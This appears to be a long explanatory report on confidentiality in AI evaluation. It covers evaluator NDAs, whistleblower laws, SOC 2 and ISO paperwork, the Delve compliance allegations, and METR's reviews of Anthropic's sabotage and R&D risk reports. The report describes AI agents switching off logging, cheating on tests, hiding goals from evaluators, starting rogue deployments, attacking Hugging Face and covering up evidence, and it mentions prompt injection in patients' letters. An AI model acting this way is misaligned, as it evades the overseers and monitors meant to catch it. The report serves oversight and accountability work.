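Critics say an organisation can't be independent if the company it assesses controls what it sees and publishes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this case against OpenAI's November agreements, objecting that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

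The terms of an evaluator's contract may matter less than its hope of getting another. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to the developer's staff. They suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or requiring a break before evaluators join a company they have assessed. METR says openly that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller judgments during it.

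An evaluator who refuses to sign an NDA can still test public products, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, sees a possible conflict of interest in the contracts.

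AEF-1 does not remove these pressures either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members already have extensive ties to AI companies through their funding and staff. In a second article, he looks for gaps in the standard. For example, its question about simultaneous employment misses people who recently left a developer or are negotiating a job there. One evaluator on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job and could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the question required. He also notes that medical journals routinely ask about recent interests, and that *PNAS*, a general science journal, asks about the previous 48 months.

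Developers reply that confidentiality makes serious assessment possible. OpenAI says that NDAs let it share non-public information with assessors, and points to reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that it cleared for publication. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would have exposed commercial secrets and helped other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

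McCandlish's argument is plausible for technical details, and Anthropic let METR publish criticism in March that it had the power to block. OpenAI's examples are weaker evidence because they show only which reports it approved, not whether it refused any others. Since refusals can stay secret, outsiders can't estimate how often developers block unfavourable reports. If developers let every evaluator announce an assessment when it starts, as METR could in March, people would at least notice if no report followed. Such announcements seem unlikely to expose any legitimate secret.

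### What an NDA can't forbid

Evaluators also depend on employees for accurate information, and employees have their own confidentiality agreements. In 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman said OpenAI had removed clauses requiring employees to stay silent and allowing the company to revoke stock options it had already granted.

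In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If he is right, employees may be reluctant to share information with outside evaluators, even when the evaluators' agreements give them broad rights to publish.

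Some laws override confidentiality agreements, mostly to let people report to the authorities:

- The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers claims under trade secret law, and the Act doesn't expressly extend it to breach of contract.
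- Under Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the Commission about a possible securities violation. This could matter if a developer misled investors about its safety controls.
- California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects the developer's own staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and doesn't mention outside evaluators.
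- The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and they can't sign away its protection. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that Act.

Apart from SB 53, these protections apply only to suspected breaches of the law, and a model can be worrying even if its developer has broken no law. They mostly protect reports to an authority, and they give much less help to an evaluator who wants to warn customers or publish a paper. In the invented example, the agent switched off its logging in 12 of 200 runs, which probably isn't illegal in itself. A US assessor could report it more safely if OpenAI had told investors or a regulator that this never happened. Otherwise the assessor would probably still need OpenAI's written approval.

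## Security reports and questionnaires for customers

Unlike evaluators, enterprise customers rarely negotiate their confidentiality terms. They read the developer's ready-made documents and ask about whatever isn't explained there. Most of these are the kinds of documents that companies have long used to check the information security of cloud suppliers. A customer can learn a fair amount from them about how a developer protects data, but very little about whether its model will refuse a dangerous request.

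### From the first request to the signature

Consider a hypothetical example, based on real documents and terms, in which a hospital group wants its staff to summarise patients' letters with ChatGPT Enterprise. The group's security analyst starts at the developer's trust portal, a website with compliance documents and answers to common security questions.

Anyone can view OpenAI's certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, on the company's *Trust Portal*. Only users who log in can view its SOC 2 report, the independent accountant's review. The current report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and the previous one covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them.

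Anthropic names its certifications on a public help page and asks customers to request copies through its portal. StackPosture's *Anthropic*, a page from a site that tracks suppliers' certifications, lists the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on the company's everyday security, as available under an NDA. The page also names 18 subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customer data, taken from Anthropic's own list. Anthropic's portal also carries its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. Unlike the SOC 2 report, the framework is public, because California's SB 53 requires developers to publish such a document. Mistral AI's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* likewise sends customers to a portal to request the reports.

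Portals screen access requests to separate real customers from the merely curious. *OpenAI Adds a Security Portal* (e-Discovery Team, 2023) reports that when OpenAI opened its portal in 2023, it instantly rejected the writer's request because he had given a personal email address. A check like this keeps out casual readers, but it probably does little to stop an attacker willing to register a company domain.

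The next step is a click-through NDA. Salesforce, a business software company, distributes a copy of OpenAI's report on its *SOC 2 Report* page, which shows the terms above the download. Anyone who views the report accepts the terms. The analyst also accepts them on behalf of the hospital and declares that she has the authority to do so, though she may not.

Under these terms, the hospital may use the report only to decide whether to use OpenAI's services. It must limit access to employees who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements. It can't give the report to anyone outside that group without OpenAI's written consent. Read literally, this includes its insurer and any outside security consultant. The terms contain the usual exceptions but set no end date, unlike those in OpenAI's published researcher contract. Salesforce attaches almost identical terms to Microsoft's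 report on its Azure OpenAI service.

The analyst then sends the hospital's own questionnaire. Security questionnaires include questions such as whether all staff must sign confidentiality agreements as a condition of employment, which appears in AlertMedia's *Trust Center*. Suppliers receive many questionnaires, so some complete a standard one once and offer it to everyone. One of the best known is the CAIQ, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, which has yes, no or not-applicable questions about cloud security and space to justify each answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) includes a CAIQ for the chatbot Grok.

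OpenAI takes part in the same public registry at the lowest level. Its *Security & privacy* page describes its business products as "evaluated" by the registry, but the badge on that page is for a Level One self-assessment. The badge is the better guide for an analyst, because at that level suppliers answer questions about themselves.

A large customer can often arrange a call with the developer's security staff to settle what remains, while a small one may get only the portal. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, suggests questions that would suit such a call:

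- Does the report cover the systems that the customer will actually use?
- When did the auditor test them, and what has changed since?
- Who did the audit, and did they have a conflict of interest?
- Are the findings plausible, or suspiciously clean?

If the call takes place in November 2026, the latest evidence in OpenAI's report will be more than four months old. The analyst would want to know about any new suppliers or major changes since June, and whether the report covered the feature that summarises letters.

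A spoken assurance is of little use unless it is written down, so the hospital should put anything it relies on into the contract, alongside the data processing terms and the business associate agreement. OpenAI offers both, and US law requires a business associate agreement when a supplier handles patients' records for a hospital.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

Accountants write SOC 2 reports under standards set by their US professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Because developers keep theirs behind NDAs, outsiders seldom see one. METR has put its own on its website. For METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, the accounting firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. It has four sections, and a fuller kind of report adds a fifth element:

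- In the opinion, the auditor states what it examined and what it concluded. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's description was fair and that its controls were suitably designed, "in all material respects".
- In management's assertion, the company confirms the same things about itself. The auditor then tests that claim, so the company remains responsible for it.
- The system description covers the infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. METR's includes a network diagram and names the products it uses for logins, passwords and monitoring.
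- The criteria are the requirements that every company faces in a given category, and the controls are what this company does to meet them. One criterion asks the company to remove people's access when they no longer need it, and METR lists the controls that are supposed to achieve this.
- The auditor's tests and their results appear only in a Type 2 report. They include any exceptions, meaning cases where a control didn't work as described.

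These reports can cover five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add others. METR's report covers only security. OpenAI's also covers availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity.

A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, which for METR was 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The difference is easy to overlook because both reports have the same name on the cover and similarly worded opinions. Insight Assurance's conclusion holds only "if its controls operated effectively", and the firm didn't test whether they did.

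The conclusion in METR's report also holds only if Amazon Web Services, which hosts METR's platform, carries out its own security controls. The report assigns the physical security of the servers to Amazon and doesn't assess it, so METR reads Amazon's own SOC 2 report every year. AI developers that rent computing power also depend on their providers' controls, and their customers may need to read two or three reports to check how one piece of data is protected.

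Insight Assurance's report ends with a clause that reserves it for METR, METR's current and prospective users and partners, their advisers, and regulators, who should all understand what such a report can and can't establish. This helps protect the auditor from being sued by strangers who misread its opinion. The clause restricts who should use the report but doesn't quite require secrecy, so developers add an NDA, because the network diagram and list of software would help an attacker plan. A company that wants a report it can share freely can commission a SOC 3 report, which leaves out the detailed controls and tests.

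### One control in METR's report

METR holds information that AI developers want kept confidential. METR says this includes the performance and identity of unreleased models, and sometimes their existence. A developer deciding whether to share such a model would want to know who at METR can access it.

METR says it reviews people's access to the platform every three months to check that it is still appropriate, and tracks any necessary changes until they are complete. It also says that access depends on a person's role, and that it removes a departing employee's access within three days.

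METR's description of its access reviews gives enough detail to judge their design. Someone who changes teams within METR might keep access they no longer need for up to three months, unless another control catches it sooner. A developer may find that too long for a model whose existence is secret and ask for monthly reviews. The description also mentions other protections for this material, including code names, separation between teams and encryption.

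But the report doesn't show who carries out the reviews, how many people can open a developer's data, or how many permissions METR removed last time. It also doesn't show that any review took place. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might have inspected the records of two of the year's four reviews. If one had finished five weeks late, the report would list that as an exception, often with the company's explanation, and the reader could decide whether the delay mattered.

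The report also has a gap that a reader can find without inside knowledge. METR's security commitments include penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. Its list of controls includes continuous scans for known vulnerabilities, but no penetration tests. METR may well have commissioned some, since it says it consults security firms, but the reader would have to ask, and the follow-up call is a good time to do so.

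A security report's scope matters as much as the controls it describes. METR's report excludes the sandboxes where its developers try things out. If an AI developer's report covered only the systems that serve customers, it would likewise leave out the research computers where engineers train new models and store their weights. That might not matter to a customer worried about its own data, but scope is the first thing to check for anyone worried about model theft.

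### Certificates, penetration tests and AI schemes

An ISO 27001 certificate is much shorter than a SOC 2 report. It confirms that an outside body has audited how a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls and corrects failures, and it names the parts of the business covered. It doesn't describe the controls or any weaknesses the auditor found. A companion document, the statement of applicability, lists which of the standard's controls the company has adopted and why it left out the rest. OpenAI's portal lists a statement of applicability.

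ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A company must assess how its AI systems could affect people, assign responsibility for them, and manage them from design to retirement. OpenAI says its ISO 42001 system covers its models and its consumer and business products. Anthropic also holds a certificate, issued by Schellman, a certification body overseen by a US accreditation board. Because the standard is about management, an auditor doesn't have to attempt jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and can instead check that the company has a procedure for testing its models and keeps records of the results.

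Penetration tests involve real attacks, but customers normally get only a summary. ioki, a transport software company, releases its summary on request and says it covers the scope, methodology and key findings of the latest outside test. The scope is especially important to check with AI companies because "red team" has two meanings. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says independent third parties carry out red-team assessments of its infrastructure. That means trying to break into its computers, whereas safety researchers usually use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave.

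Two newer schemes deal with AI more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance has an AI version of its questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, which adds questions about how a company protects models, training data and outputs. The questions can prompt a developer to disclose that it has a filter, but the answers are the developer's own account. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance for AI agents. It requires outsiders to test the product itself at regular intervals, including by trying to make it produce harmful outputs or leak data.

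| Document | Who checks | What it covers | Does it test the model's safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An accountant | The design of security controls on one date | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accountant | Whether those controls worked over a period | Not normally |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages information security | No |
| ISO 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages its AI systems | No, but it covers the company's testing procedures |
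| Penetration-test summary | A security firm | Weaknesses in networks and applications | Usually not |
| CAIQ or AI-CAIQ | Usually the developer itself | Cloud security, plus AI risks in the newer version | No, but the AI version asks about them |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor and outside testers | A particular AI product | Yes, for common kinds of failure |

In principle, a developer could include its misuse filter in a SOC 2 report, because companies write their own lists of controls for these reports. The auditor could then confirm that the filter was switched on all year and that two people approved every change to its threshold. This would be useful because an outside tester who only sends prompts to the model couldn't establish either fact. But the auditor is an accountant and isn't equipped to measure how many requests for help with a pathogen get past the filter.

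AIUC-1 comes closest to testing safeguards, though it's aimed at failures businesses worry about, such as a support agent that invents a refund policy or reveals another customer's details. If a product built on a model passed, the hospital could have some confidence in that product, but the result wouldn't settle whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Testing for that takes specialists and usually more access than a product test provides.

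The hospital may not need an answer to that question, but it does need to know whether a malicious instruction hidden in a patient's letter could make the model reveal other patients' records. SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates don't normally cover this. The analyst would have to find the developer's published results for that kind of attack or run a trial with fake letters.

### How far to trust the paperwork

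A questionnaire is useful only if companies with better answers are safer, and there is some evidence that they can be. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its cybersecurity questionnaire with their later insurance claims, and found that several of the practices they reported were associated with fewer incidents. Multifactor authentication helped mainly when companies used it everywhere that mattered, so a plain "yes" to the question "Do you use multifactor authentication?" may be true but reveal little about a company's risk.

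This result may not apply to the answers suppliers give their customers. A company that misleads its insurer risks losing its cover when it makes a claim, but a supplier filling in a customer's questionnaire mainly wants the sale. The correlation may also exist because companies that report good practices are better run in general. Nobody has comparable data on AI safeguards, because few insurers have received many claims about them yet.

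SOC 2 reports are supposed to spare customers from relying on a company's own claims by bringing in an independent accountant. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that this had failed for hundreds of companies. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve, a compliance software start-up valued at around $300 million the year before, of helping its clients fake evidence and of writing the auditors' conclusions itself.

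DeepDelver claims to work for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with others. According to the post, the software came with minutes of board meetings and accounts of security incidents that never happened, and clients only had to click to accept them. Delve's salespeople cut their price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. The client's trust page went live before the client had done any work, and it listed a penetration test when the client had only run a scan. DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms that approved whatever they received.

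The allegation about the reports themselves rests on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential drafts. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) cites the claim that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors, with only the company's name, logo and signature changed.

Delve denies issuing compliance reports. In its reply, as summarised by Blasting News, the company says it is an automation platform that gathers information for independent, licensed auditors, and that only they issue the reports and opinions. It also says that it gives clients templates for documenting their processes, not pre-filled evidence, and that it is investigating any leak. DeepDelver responded that Delve had not answered several accusations, including those about the auditors and the trust pages.

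Both accounts could be partly true, since outside firms may have signed every report but relied on text that Delve had drafted. The important question is whether those firms tested anything themselves. Identical wording doesn't settle this, because accountants use standard language for their opinions and many companies describe their controls in stock phrases. Most of the controls in METR's report, for example, begin with "The company" and could apply to almost any technology firm. Identical descriptions of different companies' systems, or identical test results, would be much harder to explain innocently.

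DeepDelver isn't neutral either. The post admits that the author's company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it lacked the time to rewrite them. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account of how easy it was more believable, but it also gives the author a reason to blame Delve. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, hasn't verified the allegations but finds them specific enough to take seriously, which seems about right. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software itself, reports in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. That doesn't prove the allegations.

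If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients' customers may also have been misled. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications could be legally liable. Mondaq suspects that such practices are not the norm, but says there is no way to tell how common they are.

A customer can protect itself to some extent by looking up the accounting firm's licence, checking that the system description matches the product it is buying, and being suspicious of a full audit at a bargain price. DeepDelver alleges that the firms Delve used had American fronts for work done mostly elsewhere, so checking the licence alone may not help much.

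The confidentiality of the reports makes this kind of fraud harder to notice. A customer who has one report can't see that its text also appears in hundreds of others. Terms like OpenAI's forbid customers from showing reports to outsiders or using them for anything except evaluating the supplier, so two suspicious customers couldn't simply compare their copies. In the Delve case, people could compare reports only because somebody left a spreadsheet open to the public.

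## Independent experts who read the unredacted material

Expert reviewers can ask for the evidence behind a developer's argument about risk, whereas customers who download its SOC 2 report all get the same text, and few can question the people who wrote it. The reviewers can then tell the public whether they believe the argument, but readers who will never see the redacted passages have to decide how far to trust the reviewers.

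METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR has described its methods in enough detail for outsiders to see what difference the confidential material made.

### What the 2025 pilot established

Anthropic and METR first tried the process on the pilot report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose.

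According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic privately gave METR existing documents, including the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also answered questions in writing, and key employees gave interviews.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its judgment to depend on. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers. It then followed up on several points, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the evidence behind it. Outsiders have almost no other way to learn about whistleblowing inside a company, and a developer asked about it directly would have to lie outright to hide it.

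METR's main doubt about the report was whether the model could do some harmful reasoning without writing it down, in which case Anthropic's tests might have missed it.

The pilot also showed that a reviewer could get a developer to change its report before publication. METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published version. These totals are only a rough guide to how much Anthropic rewrote, because METR added some new issues and Anthropic settled others by explaining itself privately.

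### A month with the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR gives dates for each stage of its next review, which covered Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6:

- On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, including its proposed redactions. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in comments on the document and in a shared Slack channel. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and some of its questions led to several rounds of messages.
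- On 25 February, METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review.
- On 3 March, Anthropic sent METR a revised report that responded to the draft and to the earlier discussion.
- On 4 March, METR submitted two reviews for Anthropic's publication review, one of the original report and one of the revision.
- On 12 March, METR published both.

Anthropic based its argument on four general claims. It said that its training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. It also said that the model's limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security measures were in place. Anthropic then examined eight ways sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe, such as deliberately poor work on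 safety research.

METR rated most of these claims on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It gave separate ratings because a reviewer can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found significant problems in the reasoning, but none that it called critical, its term for problems severe enough to make it reject the conclusion.

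METR added that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Some of its confidence therefore came from information available to anyone. The review also came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

METR recommends that readers start with its review of the February version, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good practice. If METR had published only a review of the revised text, readers wouldn't have known what Anthropic was prepared to claim before anyone objected.

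### Four tests for a redaction

During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions using four tests, and METR used the same tests in 2026. The table summarises METR's answers.

| Test | What METR asks | Claude Opus 4 report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Relatively small technical details about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
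| Justification | Does METR agree with the stated reasons? | Yes | Broadly, with reservations about two labels |
| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
| Materiality | Does the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | Some of it mattered to METR's assessment | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

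The scope test is easier to apply when the developer marks each redaction where it occurs, as Anthropic did in both reports. Readers can then see which arguments have a gap. In 2025, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction, which readers couldn't have checked themselves.

For the justification test, METR compared the hidden text with the reason Anthropic gave for hiding it. Anthropic labelled four of the five hidden passages in the Opus 4.6 report as protecting intellectual property. METR thought this label broadly appropriate, but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was better described as commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth passage "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

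These corrections matter because the label is often the only information readers have about a redacted passage. "Public safety" suggests that the passage might help somebody harm the public, while "operational security" suggests that it might help somebody get past the company's own defences. The labels also help answer Swire's question of whether a company is hiding something for security or competitive reasons, and in this report the reasons were mostly competitive.

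On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The exception was some information in one passage, which METR thought Anthropic could have released with little downside.

The best example of the materiality test comes from the pilot. Anthropic had redacted details of how it ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. METR considered this information especially important to its own judgment and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. The estimate itself remained secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

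All four tests apply only to passages the developer wrote and then removed. Anthropic also privately told METR many things that never appeared in any version of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included them. Several of those private answers changed METR's views, but METR said the redacted passages had little effect.

### What the private answers changed

In its review of the February draft, METR lists three objections that it dropped after hearing from Anthropic:

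- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause privately.
- METR thought Anthropic should check whether the model wrote out its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally did.
- Anthropic had reported that one test failed to bring out the model's full ability, but it hadn't given the score. It told METR that the score was low, and then added information to the revised report.

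Only the last of these answers led to an addition that METR mentions in the report itself. On the other two points, readers know that METR was satisfied but can't see everything that satisfied it.

Another objection concerned Anthropic's scans of its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards during training. The scans checked whether any environments encouraged the model to seek power. METR first considered the information about these scans significantly inadequate, but reduced this to a minor issue after Anthropic described the results, its human checks and some further scans. In response to METR's private question, Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR included the 4% figure in its published review.

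Some answers made METR more doubtful. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and had found it significantly better at this than earlier models. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered flaws. Private information about changes in the model's scale and training also made METR less reassured by the previous model's good behaviour.

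METR's largest objections remained after both the correspondence and the revision. One concerned evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 behaved well only because it noticed that the scenarios were artificial, its results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognised tests and how this affected its behaviour. Until then, METR remained uncertain whether the model was incapable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

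The other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't trust to catch worrying new abilities. METR also thought the report should explicitly rely on the assumption, made in the previous year's report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

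METR also recommended that Anthropic set aside some tests that nobody would use to improve the model, so that good results couldn't come from training towards the test. It suggested that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100% coverage.

Anthropic's revision led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic's main argument about dangerous goals considered only reinforcement learning, although such goals could plausibly arise in other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic hadn't stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Several of the minor issues concerned claims Anthropic had made without giving its reasoning.

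After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim about training and no longer saw a significant problem with the reasoning behind it. Its other ratings stayed the same. The review seems to have improved the report more than it changed anyone's estimate of the risk, which is unsurprising because METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion from the start.

### A review with nothing redacted

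METR's next review shows why counting redactions can mislead. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement on 6 March. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, then published the review on 8 May.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a section with no redactions, so the four tests did not apply, even though much of the evidence appeared only in summary. The most important evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR was able to examine the survey questions.

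The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low, but the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

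METR also worried that the survey's wording might have nudged employees towards the reassuring answer. The title named the safety level at issue, and the opening described their answers as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached it. The introduction to one table described abilities that "we don't expect to see".

Of the 16 employees, three initially thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

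METR had made a similar mistake. In March, it criticised how Anthropic followed up with these employees, but wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. The error emerged only when METR examined the survey more closely for its later review. Even then, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. An expert with confidential access can still repeat a developer's mistake if the developer provides a summary instead of the original records.

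METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. This was the most important criticism in the review, and anyone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed it.

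### Four companies in one assessment

A risk report starts with the developer's own argument, so the developer largely chooses the questions. METR wanted to choose them itself, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI systems, covering each company as a whole and then the industry. Most earlier assessments examined one model around the time of its release, which could miss risks from models used only inside a company.

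The resulting pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their internal models and answered requests for non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR used all this in private reports to the companies and then in a public report published in May.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity:

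- For means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, along with the companies' information about how they used agents internally.
- For motive, it looked at cases where agents had behaved deceptively or exceeded their instructions. Some of these came from public documents and METR's own tests, and others from incidents that companies had reported to METR in private.
- For opportunity, it examined the companies' monitoring and other safeguards.

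METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to become less reassuring within months as the agents improved.

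Many monitors work by reading the reasoning that a model writes down, so they would be much weaker if the model could do the same reasoning silently. During the pilot, METR received information about the models' architectures. Without revealing how any company had built its model, METR reported that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down.

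METR had weaker evidence on whether companies had trained their models to produce reasoning that looks clear to a human reader. Such training might make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The companies told METR that they hadn't intentionally done this, which may well be true, but METR's summary describes no independent check.

METR admits that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its judgment calls. That need also limited what the public could learn. The summary shows that monitoring systems varied in quality, but not which company had the weakest, so it is much less useful to a bank choosing a supplier than to a government wondering whether the whole industry has a problem.

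This pressure seems to come more from the need for access than from money. METR's *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have provided model access and free usage. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to offend a developer. But if the developer withdraws access to an unreleased model, METR can't buy that access elsewhere.

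METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026. As of 5 November, it had not listed a second report of this kind among its publications.

### Investigating an incident

Reviewers also investigated an incident in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to examine how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR published its findings on 26 August and titled them a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It listed the investigation among the projects it had carried out in partnership with a company.

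A reviewer of a risk report can reject an argument because it has a gap, but an investigator has to reconstruct events from logs, messages and the agents' written reasoning. If some of those records are missing, the investigator may never find out why the agents acted as they did.

METR and Redwood couldn't query the model, as Charnock and colleagues noted, so they couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed to see whether the agents would still attack. Without direct access to the infrastructure data, they presumably had to rely more on OpenAI to find and supply the relevant records. They could still learn a lot about what the agents did, but would have had more trouble establishing what caused it or whether it would happen again.

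METR had thought about these problems before its findings came out. On 28 July, it published a post about the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need, and how investigators should share what they find. In October, it argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI agents' activity as critical to security, because agents had started to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. An investigator who receives a developer's complete logs still needs to know whether the agents could have altered them.

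METR discussed the incident with legislators even though its work was confidential. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the attack, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and ways to anticipate future incidents.

### Evaluators inside the company

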